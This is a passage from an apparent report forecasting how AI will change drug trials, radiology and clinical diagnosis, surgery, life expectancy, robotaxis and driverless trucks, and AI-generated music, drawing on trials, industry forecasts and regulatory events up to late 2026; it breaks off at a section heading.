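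The most ambitious proposal is to test drugs in simulation. Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026) reports growing demand for software that predicts whether a drug is toxic, how two drugs interact, and how to adjust doses for newborns and pregnant women. These are good uses, because researchers know a lot about how the body absorbs and breaks down drugs, and some of the tests on people are hard to justify. Simulating whether a new drug works is harder, because the model would have to include the biology that the trial is meant to discover. Researchers are often wrong about that biology, which is why so many drugs fail in phase 2. Simulations are therefore likely to replace some animal tests and dose-finding studies well before they replace phase 3 trials.

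Saving time in trials would still produce more approvals in the near term than saving the same time in discovery. If these changes together cut trials and review from eight and a half years to five for every candidate that entered phase 1 from 2027, the worked example would gain 224 approvals by the end of 2036. Faster discovery would add the same number, but none before 2037.

Trials of drugs for slow processes are the hardest to shorten. Zhavoronkov sees lung fibrosis as a "gateway" to treating aging, but proving directly that a drug delays aging could mean following thousands of people for decades. Insilico used "aging clocks", measurements of chemical changes in the body that track age, to help choose its targets. If regulators accepted such a clock as evidence of benefit, a trial might take a year or two. But first a long trial would have to show that people whose clocks slow down stay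 healthy for longer.

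## Diagnosis, surgery and length of life

A new drug needs years of trials, but hospitals can use software that reads medical scans as soon as a regulator approves it and they install it. Radiology therefore looked like the first medical specialty AI would take over. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years, as The New Republic quotes him, though he allowed that it might take ten. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that neither of the two prominent AI researchers on stage with Hinton objected.

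### What happened to radiologists

Ten years later, the United States has about 10 percent more radiologists but still not enough, according to an economist interviewed in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Their average pay rose 9 percent in a year to $571,000 in 2025. *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Mousa) reports that hospitals offered a record 1,208 radiology training posts in 2025. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota has increased its radiology staff by 55 percent since 2016, according to *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* (Radiology Business).

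Gans separates Hinton's prediction, that AI would do the diagnostic work, from his advice to stop training radiologists. The advice was bad partly because diagnosis is a smaller share of the job than Hinton assumed. Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent only 36 percent of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on tasks such as supervising scans, talking to other doctors and teaching.

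If AI took over all the interpretation, the total work would fall by 36 percent at first. A 56 percent increase in scans would bring it back to its old level if the other work grew in step with the number of scans. A similar increase happened between 2000 and 2008, when the number of scans per insured patient rose by 60 percent while American hospitals were replacing film with digital images. A reader of Mousa's article objected that many radiologists now work from home and do little except read scans. Those radiologists would have much less other work left.

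The prediction has come true only in part. By 2025 the FDA had cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology, and many beat radiologists in benchmark tests. But most look for one problem in one type of scan, and their accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points at a hospital that didn't supply the training data. One radiologist told Mousa about a product that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding. According to a 2024 estimate, 48 percent of radiologists used any AI.

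In May 2025 Hinton said that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. In Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he explained that he hadn't foreseen that cheaper readings would lead to so many more scans, and that he had based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who didn't much like people and did nothing but read scans. Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, but he gives no date, so this forecast will be much harder to prove wrong. He doesn't know whether there will be more radiologists or fewer.

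### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence for AI in diagnosis comes from breast screening, where an earlier generation of software failed. In 2001 Medicare, the American public insurance program for older people, began paying radiologists extra if they used computer aids to read mammograms. By 2010 radiologists were using these aids for about 74 percent of mammograms. But Mousa reports that in a study of 43 clinics, the seven that adopted the software did 20 percent more biopsies without finding more cancer. In a 2004 experiment, specialists who saw the computer's prompts found barely half of the cancers, while others who read the same films without prompts found 68 percent. Many of those who saw prompts seem to have assumed that a film without one was clear.

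Modern AI has done much better. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read every mammogram in the group screened without AI. In the other group, the software determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and helped them spot suspicious areas.

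| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The main question was whether women in the AI group would have more cancers diagnosed between screenings, since these include cancers that screening missed. They had 12 percent fewer, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the plausible range runs from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. Gommers and colleagues had decided in advance that AI would pass if they could rule out a 20 percent increase, so it passed narrowly. According to ecancer, interim results had also shown that AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent, from two readings per mammogram to about 1.1.

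Going by the figures in the table, screening with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared between screenings. Most of the extra cancers might have been found at a later screening, in which case AI led to earlier treatment. Some might never have caused harm. The first explanation is more likely because the improvement was in invasive cancers, not the earliest, non-invasive kind, but about two years of follow-up is too short to be sure.

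### Reading scans without a radiologist

At least one radiologist looked at every scan in the Swedish trial, so the trial is only indirect evidence about AI working alone. In September 2026 the German company Vara obtained a European certificate for software that can report a screening mammogram as normal with no human reader, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. A radiologist must still read any mammogram that the software doesn't classify as clearly normal. Vara estimates that 97 percent of screening mammograms are normal, so the software could greatly reduce the number that radiologists read.

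The main study that Vara cites, of 463,094 women in Germany, didn't test this use, because people read the scans whether or not AI was used. Radiologists who used AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 for those who didn't, but the radiologists chose when to use the software, so the groups may have differed in other ways. A direct test would randomly assign normal-looking mammograms to AI alone or to a radiologist, and then count the cancers that appeared before the next screening. Fewer than 2 women in 1,000 develop such a cancer, so the trial would have to be about as large as the Swedish one.

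Vara's system monitors each site and returns it to full human reading if results drift outside set limits. Vara writes that screening programs will not switch "tomorrow", and national guidelines will determine when they may.

Eye medicine offers a useful precedent for diagnosis by AI. In 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic damage without a doctor interpreting the result. It is only for adults who have not already been diagnosed with such damage, and it must refer the patient to a specialist if the photograph is poor. Seven years later, Mousa still described it as one of the few products permitted to work alone.

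### Medical advice and treatment decisions

Giving advice is harder to automate than reading a scan, because patients leave things out and misunderstand what they hear. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* compared Google's medical chatbot, AMIE, with 21 primary care doctors on 100 simulated cases, each running over several visits. Specialists judged AMIE's treatment reasoning to be at least as good as the doctors'.

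Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, then tried AMIE on 100 real patients in Boston who had booked urgent appointments. Each patient described the problem to AMIE by text up to five days beforehand, while a doctor watched, ready to interrupt, though none had to. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 90 percent of cases, and its top three included it in 75 percent. Raters who didn't know which plans were AMIE's found them about as appropriate and safe as the doctors' plans, but less practical and less cost-effective.

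That is a good result for a first trial, though the study had no control group and excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health problems. The comparison with doctors is also hard to interpret, because the doctors could read AMIE's conversation and list of diagnoses before the appointment, which may have improved their answers, while AMIE couldn't examine anyone.

A randomized trial at clinics in Kenya run by the company Penda Health is better evidence about whether patients benefit. An earlier study at the clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), tested software that checks a clinician's notes during the consultation and suggests corrections. Clinicians with the software made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. In the trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues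 randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the software and followed more than 9,000 patients for two weeks.

Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were instead 23 percent lower with AI, but the plausible range ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The trial therefore makes a large benefit unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one. Clinicians with AI did write better notes and more appropriate treatment plans.

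Better plans may have done so little for patients partly because clinicians often ignored the software. Experts reviewed 1,000 of its most serious warnings and judged 92 percent of the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed it fully in only 20 percent of cases and partly in another 57 percent. The experts thought 72 percent of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified. A more accurate model wouldn't fix that by itself, although clinicians might come to trust one that was right more often. The trial used GPT-4o, which was far behind the best models by late 2026.

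Members of the public also get less help from chatbots than the chatbots' test scores suggest. In a randomized experiment with 1,298 people and ten medical scenarios, chatbots working alone identified a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time. People who consulted the same chatbots identified one less than 34.5 percent of the time, no better than people who used any source they liked. Those models are old now too, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. Google is running a nationwide randomized study with Included Health, an American healthcare provider, according to Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*. The study's results should show more about ordinary patients than the Boston study could.

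### Robots that operate

Surgery is much further from working without a doctor. In 2025 a team at Johns Hopkins University reported that a robot had clipped and cut the vessels in a gallbladder removal without human control. It succeeded on all eight pig organs it tried. However, eight successes are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 31 percent, and an organ on a bench doesn't bleed or move with the patient's breathing.

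Proving that such a robot is safe in people would take far more operations. If surgeons cause a certain serious injury once in every 200 operations, a robot would have to complete about 600 without causing one before anyone could be 95 percent confident that it was no worse. Each type of operation would need its own evidence, and a surgeon would have to stand by throughout.

Hospitals will therefore probably automate surgery as they have automated radiology, one step at a time, with a doctor responsible for the whole process. A robot that closes a wound while the surgeon watches could make results more consistent, but the surgeon would still have to be there. Many hospitals could automate routine steps by 2046. Operations with no surgeon in the room are much less likely by then, and the AI researchers surveyed in 2016 didn't expect AI to even be able to replace surgeons until 2053.

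### Payment, liability and licensing

Payment rules alone could keep American radiologists reading scans for years after AI could do the job without them. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Medicare and Medicaid, the public program for people on low incomes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. A hospital that relied on AI alone would save the radiologist's time but lose the payment. The history of computer aids for mammograms suggests that payments can also speed the spread of new technology. An extra $7 per mammogram helped to spread software that didn't find more cancers, and Medicare didn't withdraw the bonus until 2018.

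Liability is a separate obstacle. Diagnostic errors account for about a third of American malpractice payouts, and Mousa reports that many insurance contracts now exclude diagnoses that software makes by itself. Insurers worry that a single fault could harm patients in every hospital that uses the product, whereas a careless radiologist harms only the patients he or she sees. The maker of IDx-DR promises to cover a clinic's losses from the software's mistakes if the clinic follows the instructions. Other companies could do the same if they had enough money to survive the claims from a serious fault.

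Regulators also ask for much more evidence when no doctor will check the result. A company that sells an assistant for radiologists need only show the FDA that it works as well as similar products. A company that wants its software to work alone must also prove that the software will reject any scan it can't read reliably. Retraining the software means applying for approval again, so hospitals often use products well behind the best available AI. From August 2028, the European Union will require human oversight of AI in medical devices.

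Some hospital managers would adopt AI faster if they could. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, says AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists", according to AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*. The trials so far don't support him for most kinds of scan. If strong evidence for AI working alone did arrive, a change in Medicare's payment rule could bring widespread use forward by years, even if the technology didn't improve any further.

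### Deaths and life expectancy

In mid-2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panelists what slow or rapid AI progress by 2030 would do for health later in the century. These are the median expert forecasts.

| | In 2023 | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, in 2050 | 2.5 million | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
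| US life expectancy, in 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |

Many panelists doubted that new treatments would do much to reduce deaths from the three infectious diseases in the near term. Doctors can already cure most cases of tuberculosis and malaria, and the panelists blamed the remaining deaths on poverty and weak health systems. Some thought AI could still help by making poor countries richer.

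AI could also improve care at existing clinics. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that 60 percent of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur in people who had already reached the health system. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average in rich countries. The software in the Kenyan trial cost four cents per patient. Even a small benefit would justify that price, but a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on deaths or hospital stays.

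With rapid AI progress, the median expert expects American life expectancy to rise by 16 years between 2023 and 2100. That is only slightly more than the 13-year rise over the equally long period from 1946 to 2023. With slow progress, the expected gain is less than half that earlier rise.

Sixteen more years of life would still be a great achievement, because the easier gains have already been made. Earlier generations gained many years by preventing childhood deaths, which are now rare in rich countries. An adult's risk of dying roughly doubles every eight years, so halving the risk at every age would add about eight years of life, and adding sixteen would require cutting it by about three quarters.

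If US life expectancy rose steadily from 2023, it would reach about 81 years by 2046 with slow AI progress and 84 with rapid progress. Three years is a large difference in public health, but not all of it would have to come from new medicines. Some panelists pointed out that people in Monaco and San Marino already live longer than Americans, so the United States could gain years by catching up with countries whose drugs are no better.

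## Self-driving taxis, trucks and private cars

In hospitals, a doctor still checks almost everything AI does, but some taxis already carry paying passengers with no driver aboard. People can order these robotaxis in parts of more than a dozen American cities, but robotaxis make only about one in 200 of the country's ride-hailing trips (rides booked through an app such as Uber). Driverless trucks are rare, and nobody can buy a private car that drives itself without supervision.

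### Driver assistance and driverless cars

Chang, Sheridan and colleagues (2026) estimate in the Goldman Sachs report *Global AVs* that about 80 percent of new cars in the United States and Europe can steer and brake by themselves in some situations. These systems only assist, because the driver has to keep watching the road. The standard scale, from the engineering body SAE International, ranks cars largely by how much attention they require from a person.

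| Level | What the car does | What the person does | Where it stood in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Steers, brakes and keeps its lane | Watches the road all the time | Most new cars |
| 3 | Drives itself in some conditions, such as on a highway in good weather | May look away, but must be ready to take over | A few models |
| 4 | Drives itself within a set area | Nothing, and need not be in the car | Robotaxis and a few trucks |
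| 5 | Drives itself anywhere | Nothing | Does not exist |

The system that Tesla sells to car owners as Full Self-Driving is at level 2, despite its name.

Level 4 requires far greater reliability than level 2. A system that makes one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles might be useful at level 2, because an alert driver would catch nearly all its mistakes. Robotaxis from Waymo, a sister company of Google, drove about 360,000 miles a day in California in the summer of 2026. At that error rate, they would make 36 dangerous mistakes a day, with no driver to correct them.

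### Why services start in small areas

Robotaxi companies usually make the task easier by keeping their cars inside a *geofence*, the boundary of an area they have mapped in detail and tested. Preparing a new area takes time. Waymo announced tests in Austin in August 2023 but didn't fully open the service there to the public until early 2025. Each city has its own weather, driving habits and rules, and the company also needs somewhere to charge and clean the cars. Tesla argues that a system without detailed maps will spread faster in the long run.

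Remote workers help when the software is unsure. For example, if an emergency vehicle with flashing lights is parked at the entrance to a lane, a Waymo car can prompt a worker to say whether the lane is closed. The software still does the driving and follows the worker's answer only if it can do so safely. Waymo has said that about 70 of these workers are typically on shift for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, not all of which are on the road at once.

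### Waymo in late 2026

Waymo carries most of America's robotaxi passengers. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, reports that it began service in Tampa, San Diego and Denver on September 1, bringing its total to 13 metropolitan areas. Some reports from November give the total as 15. According to Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, the company was then providing more than half a million trips a week on ordinary streets. But it had already reached 500,000 a week in March, and its target for the end of the year was a million a week.

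Waymo's round numbers make its recent growth hard to measure, but California requires detailed reports. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) shows that the company gave 1.53 million rides there in September, or about 357,000 a week. That was 50 percent more than a year earlier, but only 8 percent above the weekly peak in April. July and August were weak, probably because Waymo suspended freeway trips in May and restored them gradually from the end of July.

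| Waymo in California | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rides | About 4.2 million | 4.08 million |
| Miles driven | About 28 million | 33.3 million |
| Share of miles with no rider aboard | 41.1% | 47.9% |
| Collisions per million miles | About 10 | 6.0 |
| Stops for remote help per 1,000 miles | 4.9 | 4.9 |

The cars drove 18 percent farther but gave 3 percent fewer rides. Empty miles wear out the cars, add to traffic and take up remote workers' time, since the cars need help about as often per mile with or without passengers. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo may have been preparing for new territory. In August, California allowed Waymo to expand from five counties to 18, so preparation could explain part of the increase. If the share of empty miles stays near half once those areas are open, a lack of passengers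 is the more likely cause.

### Are robotaxis safer than human drivers?

The evidence on ordinary crashes strongly favors Waymo. The company calculates that its cars have 83 percent fewer crashes that set off an airbag, and 82 percent fewer that injure someone, than human drivers in the areas where it operates. Chang and colleagues also cite a study by the insurer Swiss Re, in which Waymo's cars led to 88 percent fewer claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for injuries.

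Waymo has an interest in the first set of figures, and the result depends partly on which human drivers are used for comparison. But the advantage is too large for a modest bias to explain. Even if the comparison made human drivers look twice as dangerous as they are, Waymo would still have 64 percent fewer injury crashes. The insurance claims also support this conclusion. California's figure of 6.0 collisions per million miles is a poor basis for comparison, because the state counts even slight contact, which people seldom report.

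Deaths are too rare to draw a firm conclusion about whether driverless cars are less deadly than human drivers. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles driven, and Waymo's cars had driven only 100 million miles without a driver by July 2025, according to S&P Global Mobility, a firm that analyzes the car industry.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways from November 11, 2026, despite the company's good crash record, calling its operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo had suspended freeway trips in May because its cars had driven into construction zones, and it recalled 3,871 vehicles to fix the software. On November 5, three of its cars drove into a closed construction area on Highway 101, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on a different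 freeway. After the ban, Waymo paused freeway trips everywhere. It had offered them in five of its 13 areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

The incidents on Highway 101 caused no collisions or injuries, so they don't appear in the crash figures, but a car that enters a work zone at freeway speed could kill several people. As with diagnostic software, one fault affects every copy, though in principle one update can also correct the whole fleet, which is a great advantage over retraining millions of drivers. In this case the first correction evidently didn't work. The ban will last until Waymo gives the state enough evidence that its cars can handle work zones and emergency vehicles.

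### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese services

Waymo's American rivals are much smaller. In September 2026 Tesla had a few hundred robotaxis and Waymo had about 4,000, according to The Daily Upside's *Uber, Waymo and Tesla Accelerate Into an Autonomous Future*. Tesla began in Austin with an employee monitoring each car from inside, and removed these monitors from some cars in January. It hopes the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel, will help it compete on price.

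Amazon's Zoox also builds a vehicle without normal controls. By December 2025 it was offering free rides along the Las Vegas Strip and in parts of San Francisco, and its factory could assemble more than 10,000 vehicles a year. But American safety rules are written for cars with a steering wheel and pedals, and an exemption from the rules covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year, less than a quarter of the factory's capacity.

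China has the only robotaxi market similar in size to that of the United States. McKinsey's *Where to next?* put weekly rides around the beginning of 2026 at more than 250,000 in China and 450,000 in the United States. Chinese robotaxis cost less than $40,000 to build, while American ones have historically cost more than $100,000. According to S&P Global Mobility, the Chinese company Pony.ai reported that its newest cars in Guangzhou became profitable across the city within two weeks of their commercial launch, averaging 23 rides a day.

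In April 2026, Goldman Sachs forecast that China would have 14,000 robotaxis that year and 705,000 in 2030, or 12 percent of the country's shared cars (Internet Info Agency, 2026). To reach that number, the fleet would have to grow about 2.7-fold every year. Europe will probably start later, since the World Economic Forum expects it to be cautious until at least 2030 (*Autonomous Vehicles*, 2025). The Forum also expects large numbers of robotaxis in 40 to 80 cities worldwide by 2035, mostly in China and the United States.

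### How much of American ride-hailing could be driverless by 2030?

In 2025 the expert panel LEAP forecast the share of US ride-hailing trips that would have no human driver in 2030. The median forecast was 20 percent among experts, 12 percent among the public and 8 percent among superforecasters. Goldman Sachs also forecast about 8 percent that year.

Murphy and colleagues gave the panelists a starting figure of 0.27 percent, which they calculated by dividing Waymo's 36,000 trips a day in April 2025 by an estimated 13.6 million ride-hailing trips a day nationwide. The national total is about 95 million trips a week, so half a million trips a week is about 0.5 percent.

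Spending on ride-hailing gives a rough check. Chang and colleagues estimate that Americans spent about $64 billion on rides with human drivers in 2025. If the average ride cost $17, the median price in San Francisco according to Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*, there were about 72 million rides a week, and Waymo's share would now be 0.7 percent. Rides are probably cheaper in most other places, which would mean more rides and a share closer to 0.5 percent.

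The next table starts from 0.5 percent in late 2026 and assumes that the total number of trips stays the same.

| Forecast or trend | Share at the end of 2030 | Trips a week | Growth needed each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | 20% | 19 million | 2.5 times |
| Public | 12% | 11 million | 2.2 times |
| Superforecasters, and Goldman Sachs in 2025 | 8% | 7.6 million | 2 times |
| Waymo's average growth since December 2024 | About 4% | 4 million | 1.7 times |
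| Waymo's latest yearly growth in California | 2.7% | 2.5 million | 1.5 times |

The experts' forecast requires much faster growth than Waymo has recently achieved. If the institute counted the whole of 2030 instead of its last weeks, the share would have to grow even faster, 2.8-fold a year. Waymo's growth since 2024 may be somewhat higher than the table shows, because "more than half a million" is a minimum.

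The experts' median forecast for 2027 was 7.3 percent, which would require the share to grow about 14-fold in a year. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helped write the LEAP paper, explains his lower forecast in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He started from the 0.27 percent and assumed it would double every year, which gave 2.2 percent for 2027 and 17.3 percent for 2030. On that path the share would be about 1.1 percent at the end of 2026, roughly twice the actual figure.

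In April 2026, Goldman forecast US robotaxi revenue of $19 billion in 2030, up from the $7 billion it forecast in 2025. It now expects about 63,000 robotaxis that year instead of 35,000. Their share of trips would depend on how busy they are.

| Trips per car per day | Share of US ride-hailing trips with 63,000 robotaxis |
|---|---|
| 18 (Waymo in late 2026, roughly) | 8% |
| 24 (Goldman's estimate for Waymo in 2025) | 11% |
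| 40 (Goldman's forecast for Waymo in 2030) | 18% |

The first row is Waymo's half a million weekly trips divided by its 4,000 cars, some of which may not yet be in service. If the cars really are less busy than in 2025, Goldman's assumption of 40 trips per car a day looks optimistic. Goldman also expected Waymo to average 960,000 American trips a week in 2026, which now looks far too high.

Geography also limits robotaxis' share of trips. In San Francisco, Waymo had about 30 percent of the ride-hailing market 20 months after its full launch. But the metropolitan areas where it operated in April 2026 contained only 17 percent of the country's potential riders, or 29 percent with the areas where Goldman expects it to launch next. If robotaxis had 30 percent of the market in all these areas, they would make about 9 percent of ride-hailing trips nationwide. To reach the experts' figure of 20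 percent nationwide, they would need nearly 70 percent of the market in these areas.

The superforecasters' 8 percent therefore looks achievable but optimistic, and 4 percent is at least as plausible. Even 4 percent would be compatible with a large change by 2046. If the ratio of driverless to other trips grew only 1.5-fold a year, robotaxis would provide most US ride-hailing trips by late 2039.

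The curve might flatten before then. Truslow and Higgins, of the Eno Center for Transportation, a research organization, point out that a company that owns expensive cars wants to keep them busy day and night. If a city needs 1,000 taxis on a quiet morning and 3,000 on a Saturday night, buying 3,000 robotaxis would leave two thirds of them idle for much of the week. Human drivers can cover the peaks because they already own their cars and can choose to work only when fares are high. Lyft paid for the research and would benefit from a system that combines robotaxis with human drivers. The argument is sound while robotaxis remain expensive, but it would weaken if they became cheaper.

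### What could speed growth up or stop it

A single year without growth would reduce the share at the end of 2030 from 20 percent to about 8 percent, assuming it stayed at 0.5 percent throughout 2027 and then grew 2.5-fold a year. A fatal accident in a work zone could easily delay growth by that long, especially if several states reacted together. Mayland also says that a regulatory backlash after an accident could slow growth.

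Rules differ widely between states. California requires several permits and regular reports, while Texas has few restrictions. In Washington, D.C., companies could test self-driving cars in the spring of 2026 but couldn't run a fully driverless service. A federal law that overrode these local rules could open many cities to driverless services at once. Raising the limit on the number of cars without steering wheels would help Zoox and the Cybercab most. Waymo could also gain many passengers by offering more airport trips, since 15 percent of Uber's 2025 ride revenue came from trips that started or ended at an airport.

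Price is probably the biggest influence in the long run. Goldman Sachs' *Robotaxis Are Forecast to Become a $400 Billion Market in 2035* (2026) projects that the direct cost of running an American robotaxi will fall below $1 a mile by 2035, compared with average ride-hailing fares of more than $2 today. Part of the saving would come from having one remote worker for every 26 cars instead of one for every six.

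Existing ride-hailing companies can also respond to robotaxis. Gridwise found that ride-hailing platforms' share of fares in San Francisco fell from 19 to 10 percent between spring 2024 and spring 2026, while the median fare stayed the same. Competition from Waymo may be the reason, though the study can't separate its effect from other causes. If platforms leave more of the fare to drivers, more people will keep driving, and it will be harder for robotaxis to win the market.

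### Driverless trucks

In 2016, AI researchers' median forecast was that AI would be better than people at driving a truck by 2027. By the end of 2025, Aurora, a leading American developer, had 10 driverless trucks and planned to have more than 200 a year later. The researchers' date will be about right for highway trips between depots in Texas if such trucks keep working safely, but it will be too early for trucking in general, which includes snow, narrow streets and crowded loading docks.

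A driverless truck can work much longer hours. American truckers are allowed to drive at most 11 hours a day, so at 60 miles an hour they cover up to 660 miles. A driverless truck that stopped for only two hours a day could cover 1,320. Goldman estimates that a driverless truck costs $8.56 a mile to run in 2025, more than three times the $2.55 for a truck with a driver. It expects the driverless truck to become the cheaper of the two in 2028.

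In 2025, Goldman forecast that driverless trucks would cost $1.89 a mile by 2030. A year later, it forecast a higher cost, $2.03 a mile, even for 2035. Some of the change may come from a different method of calculation, but it is a reason to treat the 2028 date with caution.

Chang and colleagues expect about 24,000 driverless trucks in the United States in 2030 and 161,000 in 2035. Goldman's earlier report described 25,000 trucks as less than 1 percent of the commercial fleet, so 161,000 would be at most about 6 percent. The World Economic Forum also expects driverless trucks to run long routes between depots first, because the business case is clearest there. Human drivers could then handle the city streets at each end.

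However, those long routes are almost entirely on freeways, so freeway problems like Waymo's could affect trucks more than taxis. A robotaxi can still make short trips across a city without freeways, but a truck driving between Dallas and Houston has no practical alternative. Trucks are also heavier and take longer to stop when they unexpectedly encounter workers on the road.

### Private cars

Private cars make up most of the world's vehicles and do most of the driving, so how much road travel changes by 2046 will depend largely on them. As of June 2026, no company was selling a car that could drive itself without supervision. S&P Global Mobility forecasts that about 85,000 driverless passenger vehicles, including robotaxis, will be sold in the United States in 2035, or 0.5 percent of sales, and 375,000 in China, or 1.3 percent. The World Economic Forum expects driver-assistance systems,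 rather than driverless ones, to dominate new private cars through 2035 and beyond.

Earlier forecasts were higher. Goldman Sachs' *Partially autonomous cars forecast to comprise 10 percent of new vehicle sales* predicted that fully driverless models would make up about 2.5 percent of the world's new cars by 2030, in a forecast the bank had already revised because progress was slower than it had expected.

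Driverless cars' share of the cars on the road will lag behind their share of new sales, because people keep their cars for a long time. The United States has about 300 million vehicles, and about 16 million new ones are sold there each year. If every new car replaced an old one, it would take almost 19 years to replace them all. The table assumes that no driverless car is scrapped before 2047.

| Sales of driverless cars | Share of US vehicles at the end of 2036 | Share at the end of 2046 |
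|---|---|---|
| Every new car from the start of 2030 | 37% | 91% |
| Start in 2030 and rise steadily to all new cars over 15 years | 9% | 51% |
| Start in 2035 and rise steadily to all new cars over 15 years | 1% | 26% |
| S&P's 0.5 percent of sales in 2035, then doubling every year | Less than 1% | 28% |

The first row is an upper limit that nobody expects to be reached. Even in the last row, where every new car is driverless from 2043, fewer than a third of the vehicles on the road would be driverless by the end of 2046. The effect on traffic and safety would be somewhat larger than this share suggests, because people tend to drive new cars more than old ones.

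Robotaxis could shorten the wait if households gave up their own cars, but the price would have to fall a long way. Goldman estimates that owning and running a car costs 77 cents to $1 a mile. At the higher figure, a household driving 10,000 miles a year pays about $10,000, while ride-hailing the same distance would cost more than $20,000. Robotaxi fares of $1 a mile would remove most of the difference, but technology that cheap would also make driverless cars affordable to own. Many people would probably prefer to own one, because it would always be outside their door with their child's seat in the back.

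A private car would also need help when its software could not handle a situation. If it requested help as often as Waymo's cars do in California, an owner who drove 10,000 miles a year would need a remote worker about once a week. Truslow and Higgins therefore expect owners to pay for a subscription that covers remote help and maps. The manufacturer would have to provide that help wherever owners choose to drive, including places where it has no local staff and has never tested a car.

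Fleet turnover would matter much less if a software update could make existing cars driverless. Tesla believes its latest models already have the necessary cameras and computers, and Mayland lists a sudden switch like this as one reason his forecast could be too low. Millions of cars could then go from level 2 to level 4 within months. Tesla's few hundred robotaxis are weak evidence that this is close, because private cars would have to handle far more kinds of road and weather. It would be stronger evidence if Tesla accepted legal responsibility for crashes that happen in customers' cars while nobody is watching the road.

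## Music, film, games and AI companions

Songs and films don't have to be proven safe before release, so entertainment is a good test of how fast AI spreads when safety is not an obstacle. Even so, AI might make songs, films, games or books that audiences judge equal to professional work long before people spend a large share of their time and money on them.

### Half of new songs, but few of the plays

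The best evidence comes from music. Deezer, a French streaming service, uses software to detect fully AI-generated songs and publishes their share of new uploads and of plays.

| AI songs on Deezer | November 2025 | April 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New songs a day | 50,000 | 75,000 | Nearly 90,000 |
| Share of all new songs | 34% | 44% | More than 50% on peak days |
| Share of plays | About 0.5% | Less than 3% | 1 to 3% |

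The earliest figures are from Deezer (2025) and the latest are from Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026). Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) reports the two shares for April, and *Dream machine* (2026), a work on the creative economy, cites the daily count for that month.

Bots account for many plays of AI songs. Streaming services such as Spotify and Apple Music divide royalties in proportion to plays, so a fraudster can upload thousands of songs and have software play them. Wendel reports that up to 85 percent of plays of AI songs on Deezer in 2025 were fraudulent. If that is still true, people listening to AI songs account for only about 0.15 to 0.45 percent of all plays.

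The low share could have causes other than dislike of AI music. Deezer keeps AI songs out of its recommendations and playlists, so few people come across them by chance. New songs also compete with decades of older music, and most new songs by unknown human musicians get few plays too. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that about 57 percent of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026 already had at least one AI song in their playlists. In the survey itself, 74 percent of people who stream music thought they had none.

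A few AI songs have reached the charts. "Walk My Walk", by the entirely AI act Breaking Rust, topped an American country chart in November 2025, according to DW. That chart counts paid downloads, which few people still buy, so a song needs far fewer fans to top it than to top the main charts.

### Can listeners tell the difference?

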